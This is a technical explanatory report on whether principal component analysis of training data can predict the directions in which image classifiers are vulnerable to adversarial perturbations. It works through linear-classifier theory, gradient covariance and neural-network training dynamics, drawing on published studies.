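# Do the principal components of training data predict where a classifier is vulnerable?

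## What does it mean for data to predict where a classifier is vulnerable?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and can label almost every ordinary photograph correctly. Yet a small change to a photograph, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the same network return the wrong label. Researchers call a change chosen for that purpose an adversarial perturbation. They have known about the problem since 2013, and it remains unsolved in 2026.

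Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of inputs varies most and least, without using a classifier. For images, a direction is a pattern of pixel changes, such as brightening every pixel, or darkening the top of the image and brightening the bottom. An adversarial perturbation is also a pattern of pixel changes, so we can ask whether the patterns PCA finds in a training set are the ones that cause a classifier trained on it to make mistakes.

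A positive answer would be useful mainly because people could find a classifier's weak directions without having the classifier. The standard method is to differentiate the classifier, which requires access to it. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model and its training data, a grey-box attacker has partial information (perhaps only the source of the data), and a black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a black-box attacker can still attack a substitute model and hope the attack also works on the target, or send the target many queries. Someone who could find the weak directions from the data would need neither the substitute nor the queries. PCA on a standard set of small images also takes a laptop only seconds to minutes,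 with no network to train. A developer could run it before any model exists to see which directions will need protection.

Xiong and colleagues describe several methods that use only a dataset to estimate an upper limit on how robust any classifier for it could be. These methods don't identify the directions in which a classifier is vulnerable.

### Perturbations and the input gradient

*From Approximation to Emergence* defines an adversarial example for an input x with correct label y as a point x + d that the classifier does not label y, where the size of d is at most some small number ε. Which points qualify depends on how size is measured. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Shifting each of 3,072 pixel values by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 but an L2 norm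 of about 0.55. On large photographs, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) allowed an L2 norm of 2,000 or an L-infinity norm of 10, each about 4% of the average image's norm (about 50,000 and 250 respectively). Neither norm models what people can see, but both make explicit how much an attacker may change the input.

Now let f(x) be a single number that the model computes, for example the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival. The classifier errs when this number drops below zero. The input gradient ∇f(x) is the list of derivatives of f with respect to each input coordinate, and for a small perturbation d

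f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + d·∇f(x).

The last term is a dot product, so the effect of d depends on how well it lines up with the gradient. With an L2 budget of ε, the strongest perturbation points along the gradient to raise the score, or directly against it to lower the score, and changes f by ε times the gradient's length. With an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε according to the sign of its derivative, which changes f by ε times the sum of the derivatives' absolute values.

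*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives both results and explains why adversarial noise does much more damage than random noise of the same size. The effects of adversarial changes to each coordinate add up, while those of random changes mostly cancel. In D dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√D in size, so with D = 3,072 a random step has roughly 1/55 of the effect of an equally long step along the gradient.

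The formula is exact only for vanishingly small steps. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that its predictions matched their experiments closely. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), however, reports that the first-order estimate of an input's distance to the decision boundary was accurate for inputs very near the boundary but could be too high or too low for those further away. A large gradient is therefore good evidence of a sensitive direction, but it does not prove that a successful attack exists along it.

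### Two covariance matrices

To run PCA on n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, subtract their mean m and form the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ.

The principal components of the data are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix C, which is computed without labels. For any unit vector v, vᵀCv is the variance of the data along v, and each component's eigenvalue is the variance along that component. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on.

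Real image data vary much more in some directions than in others. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) applies PCA to two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Dataset | Input dimensions | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 95% of variance |
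| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 (3.2% of dimensions) | 216 (7.0%) |
| MNIST | 784 | 86 (11.0%) | 153 (19.5%) |

On CIFAR-10, the other 2,974 components share a tenth of the variance, so an average component in the first 98 has about 270 times the variance of an average component in the rest. For MNIST, the same ratio at the 90% mark is about 73. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* splits the components into top, middle and low groups, which hold about 70%, 29% and 1% of the variance, and this report uses these names from here on.

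The classifier has a matrix of its own to set beside C. Take the input gradient at many inputs and average its outer product:

G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ].

The gradient covariance of a model f is G = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ]. For a unit direction u, uᵀGu is the average squared slope of f along u, so the top eigenvectors of G are directions to which the model is sensitive on many inputs. The data covariance E[xxᵀ] has the same form with x in place of ∇f(x), and its top eigenvectors are the directions in which the data vary most. This report asks how closely the eigenvectors of the two matrices agree.

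*Feature learning as alignment* (2024) calls the gradient covariance the expected or average gradient outer product. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) uses its eigenvectors to rank the directions that a network architecture is biased toward. The gradient covariance also tracks what a network has learned. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports a correlation above 0.97 between this matrix and one built from the first layer's weights, on four face-classification tasks.

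Definitions differ, which matters when comparing results. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) averages the gradients over many training runs as well as over inputs, and its inputs are Gaussian noise instead of images. It also computes the data covariance without subtracting the mean. If the mean image is large compared with the variation around it, the first eigenvector of this uncentred matrix points mostly along the mean, which PCA would have subtracted.

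Another limit is that PCA can at best predict the part of the vulnerability that many inputs share. It returns one fixed set of directions for the whole dataset, whereas the gradient can point in a different direction at every input. If the gradients had nothing in common, G would be nearly flat, with no preferred directions, yet every input could still be vulnerable.

### Three claims

People who say that the data predict a classifier's weak points can mean quite different things.

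The top-component claim is that classifiers are most sensitive along the directions in which the data vary most. The intuition is that a network learns to respond to whatever varies in its training set. Movahedi and colleagues provide support by showing that, early in training, the gradient covariance of a plain fully connected network shifts towards the data covariance.

The low-component claim is the reverse, that a classifier is weak in the directions in which the data hardly vary. The intuition is that training has little variation to learn from in those directions, so it leaves the network's behaviour there poorly controlled. Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for small networks, showing that when the data lie in a subspace, the network has large gradients pointing out of it. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) makes a related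 observation about linear classifiers, that many components with very little variance carry large weights, which an attacker can exploit.

According to the data-with-labels claim, the training inputs and labels together determine the directions in which a classifier is vulnerable, so PCA alone, which ignores the labels, cannot find them.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* describes a thought experiment in which a classifier's sensitive direction can be either the top or the lowest principal component of the data. Two classes sit at +1 and −1 along the first coordinate, and every other coordinate is noise. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is perfect, and that coordinate is its only sensitive direction. Without any change to the classifier, that direction is the top principal component if the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and the lowest if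 the noise has standard deviation 10.

One can also change the labels while keeping the inputs fixed. Movahedi and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10 images by which side of a threshold they fell on along a chosen direction. A linear classifier that learns this rule has its gradient along that direction, whichever direction they chose, but the principal components of the images don't change. So neither the top-component claim nor the low-component claim can hold for all labellings. Each has to be a claim about the labels and training methods people actually use, and it has to be supported by measurements.

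The best-known evidence for the data-with-labels claim comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The researchers perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network classified it as a randomly chosen class, gave the image that wrong label, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. The new network still scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that correlate with the classes in the original data. The experiment does not provide a way to identify those patterns from the data alone, because the researchers needed a trained network to make the perturbations.

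Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simplified setting where one can calculate the classifier's vulnerable direction directly. The two classes are Gaussian, with means +μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ. The maximum-likelihood classifier is sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ), so its sensitive direction is Σ⁻¹μ. This direction depends on both Σ and μ, and computing μ requires knowing which inputs belong to which class.

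Contrary to all three claims, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that the data may not be the cause of vulnerability. Their reason is that, for nearly all standard architectures, the summed absolute gradient at initialization grows with the square root of the input dimension, whatever the dataset. But this result concerns the gradient's size. It doesn't establish the gradient's direction after training, which is all that PCA could predict.

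### Tests and their chance levels

The most direct test measures how much of a perturbation d lies inside a k-dimensional subspace, such as the one spanned by the first k principal components. If the columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the subspace, the share of d's squared length inside it is ‖Vᵀd‖² / ‖d‖². For a random direction in D dimensions, the expected share is k/D. For the 98 components that hold 90% of CIFAR-10's variance, this is 98/3,072, or 3.2%, and a random direction's share is rarely more than a percentage point away from that. For MNIST's 86 components, the expected share is 11.0%.

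The chance level matters most for the low-component claim. A random direction would have 96.8% of its squared length outside CIFAR-10's first 98 components, so a perturbation with 97% outside them would be close to chance. To show a preference for low components, a perturbation must have less of its squared length in the top components than a random direction would, or concentrate on particular low ones.

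*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* adds up the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares. This measure has the same chance level but gives more weight to many small contributions. For example, if a perturbation has one coefficient of 10 and a hundred coefficients of 1, the large one accounts for half of the squared length but only 9% of the sum of absolute values.

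Principal angles compare two whole subspaces, such as those spanned by the top eigenvectors of C and the top eigenvectors of G. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already chosen in their own subspaces. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the angles. An angle of zero means the subspaces share a direction. Two random 98-dimensional subspaces of CIFAR-10's input space again have an average squared cosine of 3.2%, but their smallest angle is only about 70 degrees. With so many directions to choose from, some pair will line up a little by chance, so one moderately small angle is weak evidence that the subspaces are aligned.

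Movahedi and colleagues instead use a single number, the cosine similarity between the two full matrices, and compare it with the value for two random vectors in 3,072 dimensions, about 0.02. This baseline looks too low. Covariance matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so two of them have some positive similarity even when one is randomly rotated relative to the other. If the eigenvalues within each matrix are nearly equal, the similarity is close to 1 whatever the eigenvectors. A fairer baseline would keep both matrices' eigenvalues and randomize their eigenvectors.

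All of these tests are geometric. The fooling rate measures the effect on the classifier, as the share of inputs whose predicted class changes under a perturbation of a given size. Any perturbation fools some inputs if it is large enough, so its fooling rate has to be compared with that of a random direction of equal norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this comparison for CaffeNet, an early network for large photographs, at an L2 norm of 2,000. Random directions changed the prediction on 10% of images. The researchers then collected the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images, found the 100 directions that best summarized them, and drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by those directions. It fooled nearly 38% of a fresh set of images. A universal perturbation, meaning one fixed pattern that their algorithm had optimized to fool as many images as possible,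 reached 85%. Both of the higher figures required access to the network. A perturbation built from the data alone that fooled 20% of images at this norm would be clearly better than chance, but much less effective than what an attacker with access to the model can achieve.

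## What can principal components say about a linear classifier?

A linear classifier with weight vector w and offset b labels an input x positive when f(x) = w·x + b is above zero. The input gradient is w everywhere, so the gradient covariance is wwᵀ, and w is its only direction with a non-zero eigenvalue. The first-order formula for the effect of a perturbation is exact for steps of any length. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, and an attacker who can move only along another unit direction v needs a step of |f(x)|/|w·v| to reach it. Whether the principal components predict the sensitive direction therefore depends on their angles to w, which we can work out exactly for the standard training methods.

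### How training sets the weights

Take labels y of +1 and −1, equally common, and inputs with mean zero. Least squares chooses the w that minimizes the average of (w·x − y)². Setting the derivative to zero gives Cw = c, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs and c = E[xy] is their covariance with the label. So

w = C⁻¹c,

which textbooks often write as Σ⁻¹Σxy. In the coordinates of the principal components, C is diagonal, and the weight along component i is simply cᵢ/λᵢ, its covariance with the label divided by its variance.

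Fisher's discriminant, another standard method, looks for the direction that pushes the two class means μ₁ and μ₀ furthest apart relative to the spread within the classes. It maximizes (w·(μ₁ − μ₀))² / wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance within a class, and the maximum is at

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

The two methods give the same direction. If the class means are ±μ, then c = μ and C = Σ + μμᵀ, so C⁻¹μ = Σ⁻¹μ / (1 + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). The maximum-likelihood classifier that Ilyas and colleagues analysed also has the direction Σ⁻¹μ.

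Both formulas contain an inverse covariance, which amplifies low-variance directions. For the same covariance with the label, a component with a hundredth of the variance gets a hundred times the weight. This somewhat overstates the effect, because a component that hardly varies can't covary much with anything. If rᵢ is a component's correlation with the label and λᵢ is its variance, its weight is rᵢ/√λᵢ, so a component uncorrelated with the label gets no weight, however small its variance. An average CIFAR-10 component outside the first 98 has about 1/270 of the variance of an average one inside, so it needs about a sixteenth of the correlation to get the same weight.

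So a lot depends on whether the low-variance components of real images correlate with the label. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, tested this on trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He scored each component on its correlation with the label and on how much of that correlation an L2 attacker with budget ε could remove, which is ε/√λᵢ. Low-variance components were less correlated with the label and easier to attack, and no single component was both useful and easy to attack. But when Goh added up the fragile components, each with the sign that matched the label, the sum was both useful and fragile. Least squares forms sums of this kind whenever they improve the fit, so on real images we might expect the weight vector to spread over many low-variance components instead of lining up with any one of them.

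### Two datasets with nearly the same components

Suppose two classes have means ±(1, 0.1), with a variance within each class of 4 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The covariance matrix of the pooled data has 5 and 0.02 on its diagonal and 0.1 off it. The top component lies about one degree from the first axis and holds 99.6% of the variance. The weight vector is

w ∝ (1/4, 0.1/0.01) = (0.25, 10),

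which is 87 degrees away from the top component.

At the positive class mean, f = 0.25 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.25. The length of w is almost exactly 10, so the shortest step that flips the label is about 0.125. The top component's dot product with w is only 0.45, so an attacker moving along that component needs a step of about 2.8, more than twenty times as long.

Training favors the second axis because it separates the classes better. If the classes are Gaussian, a classifier that uses only the first axis is 69% accurate, compared with 84% for one that uses only the second and 87% for the best combination. The class means differ by just 0.2 along the second axis, but the standard deviation there is 0.1, so the difference is informative. It is also easy to erase, since a step of 0.1 along that axis moves a class mean halfway to the other.

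If the means are instead ±(1, 0) and the variance within each class is 0.01 along both axes, the top component is exactly the first axis and holds 99.0% of the variance. The weight vector is proportional to (1, 0), so it lies along the top component, and flipping the label of a point at a class mean takes a step of length 1.

PCA produces nearly the same result for both datasets, with a dominant component along the first axis and a minor one along the second. The sensitive direction is the minor component in the first dataset and the dominant one in the second, so nobody could identify it from the components and their eigenvalues.

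### Stopping early and penalizing large weights

The formula w = C⁻¹c describes a classifier at the end of training. If training starts from zero weights and follows the gradient of half the mean squared error in infinitely small steps (a procedure called gradient flow), each component evolves separately, according to dwᵢ/dt = cᵢ − λᵢwᵢ. The solution is

wᵢ(t) = (1 − e^(−λᵢt)) cᵢ/λᵢ.

Component i takes roughly 1/λᵢ time to learn. In the first dataset above, this time is 0.2 for the top component and 56 for the low one, so for a long time the classifier uses the top component at nearly full strength and hardly uses the low one.

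Ridge regression gets a similar result by adding a penalty ρ‖w‖² to the mean squared error. The weights become cᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ), which leaves components with variance well above ρ almost unchanged and shrinks the others. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared the two methods by matching a training time t with a penalty of 1/t. Both shrink low-variance directions the most, and they proved that the estimation error of gradient flow is never more than 1.69 times that of the matching ridge solution. For the first dataset, the match looks like this (accuracy and step length are for gradient flow):

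| Training time t | Angle between w and top component | Same angle for ridge with penalty 1/t | Accuracy | Shortest flipping step from a class mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6° | 7° | 69% | 1.005 |
| 1 | 22° | 25° | 70% | 0.960 |
| 10 | 75° | 74° | 75% | 0.342 |
| 100 | 87° | 86° | 87% | 0.134 |
| Convergence | 87° | 87° | 87% | 0.125 |

So the same data and labels produce a classifier that supports the top-component claim at t = 1 and the low-component claim at t = 100. The early classifier is also much harder to attack, but at 70% accuracy it isn't very useful.

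Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, show that the gain in robustness is general, at least when the model predicts a number instead of a class and has unlimited data. They measure the expected squared error after the worst perturbation of a given L2 size. Some point along the gradient-flow path always has an error within a factor of 1.69 of the lowest any linear model can achieve, while training to convergence can be arbitrarily worse. The guarantee depends on measuring the perturbation with the L2 norm. For norms that let the attacker move farther in some directions than in others, they construct cases where every stopping time is arbitrarily bad.

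Training on adversarial examples has a related effect. In their two-Gaussian model, Ilyas and colleagues prove that training against L2 perturbations does not change the learned means but blends the learned covariance with the identity matrix, and that the identity matrix gets more weight as the allowed perturbation grows. The inverse covariance then amplifies low-variance directions less, and the gradient can turn towards the line between the class means.

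Early stopping, ridge and this kind of adversarial training all pull w towards the class-mean difference c, not towards the top component. They make PCA a good predictor in this example only because c happens to lie within five degrees of the top component. If the means had been ±(0, 0.1), w would have stayed at right angles to the top component at every training time and under every penalty.

Even the best possible defence can leave w pointing along a low-variance direction. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) considers two Gaussian classes whose mean difference lies among the lowest-variance directions, and proves that the most accurate classifier under L2 attack is then linear, with a boundary perpendicular to those directions. This classifier is therefore most sensitive along a low component, and robust training should not change that.

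### Same inputs, different labels

New labels can change a linear classifier's sensitive direction without changing the principal components, as with the CIFAR-10 images that Movahedi and colleagues relabelled. If the inputs are Gaussian and the label is the sign of u·x for some direction u, the label's covariance with the inputs, c, is proportional to Cu, where C is the input covariance matrix. The least-squares weights w = C⁻¹c are then exactly proportional to u.

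Theoretical models of the problem also let a direction's variance and its importance to the labelling rule vary independently. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) divide the input directions into blocks and set these two quantities separately for each block. How informative a block is and how well it holds up under attack depend on both quantities.

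The thought experiment in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* instead keeps the rule and rescales the noise coordinates. The inputs' covariance with the label is (1, 0, …, 0) at either scale, so w is also (1, 0, …, 0). When the noise is large, the top component is perpendicular to w, so no step along it changes the label. Regularization doesn't help, because the noise coordinates have zero covariance with the label and their weights stay at zero throughout training.

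The dissertation argues that natural images are usually not like the large-noise case. Its evidence is that distances to the boundary measured within the top few components ranked networks by test accuracy better than ordinary distances did, with an average rank correlation of 0.66 against 0.19. That suggests the top components of images carry substantial class information. The shortest attacks may still lie along other directions. In the worked example, the top component also carries class information, but the attacker does better by ignoring it.

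### Errors from limited data

PCA can predict one part of w without labels, namely the error that comes from training on noisy examples. Least squares returns the ideal weights plus this error, and Ali and colleagues give a formula for its size. After full training on n examples, the expected squared error along component i is σ²/(nλᵢ), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. A component with 1/270 of the variance of another therefore has 270 times the expected squared error, whether or not it is related to the classes. Stopping early prevents most of this error, because the error is still small along components that training has barely reached.

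Errors in low-variance directions are also the more dangerous kind. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, assume that a linear rule with weights w* determines the true classes, and count only perturbations perpendicular to w*, which leave an input's true score unchanged. An attack of this sort works only through the error, meaning the part of the learned vector ŵ perpendicular to w*, written ŵ⊥. For Gaussian inputs, the share that an L2 attacker with budget ε can flip is

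2Φ(ε‖ŵ⊥‖ / √(ŵᵀCŵ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The quantity under the root is the variance of the classifier's scores. An error along a low component adds as much to the numerator as one along a high component but less to the denominator, so the scores bunch closer to the boundary. Vilucchio and colleagues compared classifiers with equal alignment to w* on data whose variances follow a power law, and those with their errors in the low components were more vulnerable.

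This is probably the best support that linear theory offers for the low-component claim. But it covers only the error, and PCA predicts the error's likely size along each component but not its sign, so an attacker would still have to guess which way to push. If the true weights are large compared with the error, as they are with plenty of data, the labels again determine the direction of w. The theory of boundary tilting also concerns boundaries that lean towards the data along low-variance directions, but it belongs with the discussion of those directions in neural networks.

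### A direction that every separator shares

Someone with the labels as well as the inputs can do better. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) consider all the linear classifiers that label a given training set perfectly. One of them, the maximum-margin classifier, keeps the largest possible distance γ* between its boundary and the nearest training point. Let w* now be its unit weight vector. Charles and colleagues prove that moving any training input far enough against w* (for a positive label) or along it (for a negative one) flips the label under every one of these classifiers.

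The proof is short. The vector w* is a weighted sum of training inputs, Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with weights αᵢ ≥ 0 that satisfy Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Take any other perfect classifier, with weights w, offset b and a score of at least γ > 0 on the correct side for every training point. Then

w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0.

The offset makes no difference because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero. Since the dot product is positive, a long enough step against w* lowers a positive input's score below zero.

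This is a prediction from labelled data alone, with no access to the classifier under attack, but "long enough" may be very long. Any direction that isn't perpendicular to w eventually flips the label if we choose the right sign. By that standard, even the top component in the worked example is an adversarial direction, at 2.8 against 0.125. The theorem adds that a single choice of sign works for every perfect classifier. Its bound on the step length is weaker. For each classifier, a step just longer than γ* along w* is sure to flip at least one training point, the one nearest that classifier's boundary, but other points may need a much longer step.

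Charles and colleagues extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. If both classify most of their own training points correctly and with some confidence, and the samples are large, then with high probability one direction is adversarial for both classifiers on most points in the two training sets. Finding that direction requires knowing the classifiers, because it is the maximum-margin direction of the points that both classify correctly. The result need not carry over to neural networks, even those with only two layers.

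### When the best possible classifier is vulnerable

So far the classifier has been linear regardless of the data. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, instead study the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the exact distribution of each class to pick the more likely class. No classifier can be more accurate, so if this one is vulnerable, the data is the cause.

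For two Gaussian classes with the same variance in every direction, the optimal classifier is linear. Richardson and Weiss prove that if the classes are well separated, almost every input withstands any perturbation shorter than half the distance between the means, in any number of dimensions. The top principal component of the pooled data lies exactly along the line between the means, as in the second worked dataset. The top-component claim is therefore true here, but only large perturbations succeed along that direction.

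If the classes instead have different covariances, the optimal boundary is curved. Suppose one class barely varies along some direction, while the other varies in every direction. Richardson and Weiss prove that almost every input of the first class then lies extremely close to the optimal boundary, and a tiny step along that direction changes its classification. This happens because the first class is so concentrated along that direction that any visible deviation is better explained by the second class.

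The low variance here is within one class, whereas PCA pools the two, so this doesn't prove the low-component claim. Suppose both classes have mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 on the second axis, while on the first axis one class has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 10. A step of about 0.04 along the first axis changes the predicted class of a typical input from the narrow class, and that axis is the top component of the pooled data, with a variance of 50. If the wide class has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, the step needed is about 0.02, and the same axis is the lowest component.

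Richardson and Weiss also tested how close trained classifiers come to the optimum. They fitted mixtures of Gaussians to real photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then sampled new images from the mixtures, so that they could compute the optimal classifier exactly. In 15 datasets of this kind they gave the classes matching minimal variances, a condition under which their theory predicts a robust optimum. These are the average L2 lengths of successful attacks for the task of telling smiling faces from unsmiling ones:

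| Classifier | Average perturbation length |
| --- | --- |
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 2.23 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

The linear support vector machine was the easiest to attack even though it is a maximum-margin method, which Richardson and Weiss attribute to its inability to represent the curved optimal boundary. The convolutional network can represent curved boundaries, but it was vulnerable on all 15 datasets, and in their tests training on up to a million images did not make it significantly more robust. All three trained classifiers had the same images and labels, but the perturbations needed to fool them differed in length by almost a factor of four. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the principal components, or even from the full labelled distribution, without also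 knowing the type of each classifier.

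## Why would a neural network's gradients follow the covariance of its training data?

Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to a linear classifier's weight vector, so if the weights start at zero, the vector is a weighted sum of those inputs. Gradient descent updates the first layer of a neural network in the same way, so the training data directly influence the network's input gradient.

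### The learned part of the gradient

A fully connected network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and passes the result to later layers, so we can write it as f(x) = g(Wx). Its input gradient is Wᵀ∇g(Wx), a weighted sum of the rows of W. For a training input xᵢ, the derivative of the loss with respect to W is δᵢxᵢᵀ, where δᵢ lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of Wxᵢ. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds multiples of training inputs to the rows of W. After any number of steps,

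W = W₀ + Σᵢ aᵢxᵢᵀ,

where W₀ holds the random initial weights and aᵢ collects everything that example i has contributed. The input gradient splits in the same way:

∇f(x) = W₀ᵀ∇g(Wx) + Σᵢ (aᵢ·∇g(Wx)) xᵢ.

The sum on the right is the learned part, and it lies in the span of the training inputs. The other term is left over from initialization. This decomposition is exact for any depth, loss and labels, but it requires ordinary gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, which can push the weights out of the span. In a convolutional network, the first-layer filters are sums of image patches instead of whole images.

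Melamed and colleagues use this argument for data confined to a subspace. The components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the subspace never change during training, which leads to large gradients outside the subspace. The next section discusses these gradients.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, removes the leftover term. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, prove that if training with weight decay ρ on n examples converges, the first layer satisfies

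WᵀW = −(1/nρ) Σᵢ (∇ₓℓᵢ) xᵢᵀ,

where ∇ₓℓᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss with respect to its input. The proof takes one line: set the derivative of the penalized loss to zero and multiply by Wᵀ. Each training input now enters in proportion to its loss gradient, which depends on its label. In networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two sides of the equation were highly correlated by the end of training.

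For real images, we learn little from the span alone. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, for example, almost certainly span all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. Variance matters more, because the learned part of the gradient along component k is a weighted sum of the numbers xᵢ·vₖ, whose typical size is √λₖ. With the same weights on the examples, a low-variance component therefore gets a smaller sum. But training can offset this by increasing the weights, as least squares does.

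### The start of training

Movahedi and colleagues studied how the data covariance shapes the gradients as training begins. They define the average geometry as the gradient covariance averaged over many training runs. For linear regression with random initial weights of variance σ², the average geometry starts as σ²I, with no preferred direction. Its initial rate of change is proportional to −S, where S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the uncentred data covariance (up to scale). For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, they prove that the rate of change becomes proportional to S as the width and the input dimension grow.

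The labels do not affect this initial change, because every term that contains a label also contains an odd number of random output weights and so averages to zero. Movahedi and colleagues prove this for squared-error loss and any network with a zero-mean Gaussian output layer.

The minus sign in the linear case is important, and the ReLU theorem doesn't settle the sign, because it measures agreement by the absolute value of the cosine similarity. For linear regression we can follow the rest of training with the gradient-flow formula from the previous section. If the inputs are centred, the average squared slope along component i at time t is

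σ²e^(−2λᵢt) + [(1 − e^(−λᵢt)) cᵢ/λᵢ]².

The left-hand term comes from the random initial weights and decays fastest along the top components. This term doesn't depend on the labels, so the covariance alone makes the model less sensitive along those components. Any growth in sensitivity comes from the right-hand term, which depends on c, the covariance between inputs and label. Early in training, this term is about (tcᵢ)². Since cᵢ is the component's correlation with the label times √λᵢ, a high-variance component gains sensitivity faster than a low-variance one with the same correlation.

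Movahedi and colleagues then measured the average geometry of networks trained to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from everything else. These measurements showed the fully connected network's early shift towards the data covariance, mentioned in the first section. They plot the cosine similarities on an axis that ends at 0.8 but don't list the values. A fully connected network starts with an average geometry close to the identity matrix, so a fair baseline is the identity's similarity to the data covariance, which for CIFAR-10 is at most about 0.2 after centring.

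The same pattern appeared when random labels replaced the real ones. In linear regression, this is expected because c is then a random sum of training inputs, with covariance C/n. A model that memorizes random labels will therefore tend to become sensitive along the top components first, whether or not those components are related to the classes. This is probably the best theoretical support for the top-component claim, but it applies to early training.

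### How the architecture filters the covariance

Other architectures start with preferred directions. In a small example from Movahedi and colleagues, a filter with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, slides over an input of three numbers, and the network averages the two results. The input gradient is

½(θ₁, θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂),

which is perpendicular to (1, −1, 1) whatever the weights are. Training cannot change this. Suppose the data have variance 100 along (1, −1, 1) and variance 1 in the two directions perpendicular to it. The top component then holds 98% of the variance, and the network doesn't respond to it at all.

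For a wide linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and average pooling, Movahedi and colleagues prove that the initial change in the average geometry is proportional to GSG, where G is the average geometry at initialization and S is the data covariance. Multiplying by G on both sides suppresses the data covariance in directions where the untrained network has small gradients. They conjecture that the same formula holds at initialization for every architecture. The geometric invariance hypothesis, also a conjecture, is that throughout training the gradients change only in directions where GSG is large. The evidence for it is experimental.

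Their clearest experiment uses two classes that form concentric circles in a plane, with Gaussian noise in all other dimensions. A sufficiently wide fully connected network learned to separate the circles however the plane was oriented. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, seldom did so for randomly chosen planes. ResNet18 found the circular boundary when both axes of the plane lay in directions with large initial gradients, but when one axis did not, it fitted the noise and failed on new data.

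PCA cannot explain this difference. Rotating the data rotates the principal components but leaves their variances unchanged. A fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights has the same symmetry under gradient descent, because rotating the data and the first-layer weights together leaves its outputs unchanged, and the rotated weights are as likely as the original ones. ResNet18 lacks this symmetry. Any rule that predicts sensitivity from a component's variance alone makes the same prediction for every orientation, so it must be wrong for some of them.

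Results on CIFAR-10 images support the same conclusion. For LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet18 and a vision transformer, the average geometry early in training was clearly more similar to GSG than to S. For the fully connected network, the two similarities were almost identical, as expected when G is close to the identity. Movahedi and colleagues left out normalization layers in these tests because they complicate the calculation of G, so the networks differed somewhat from those used in practice.

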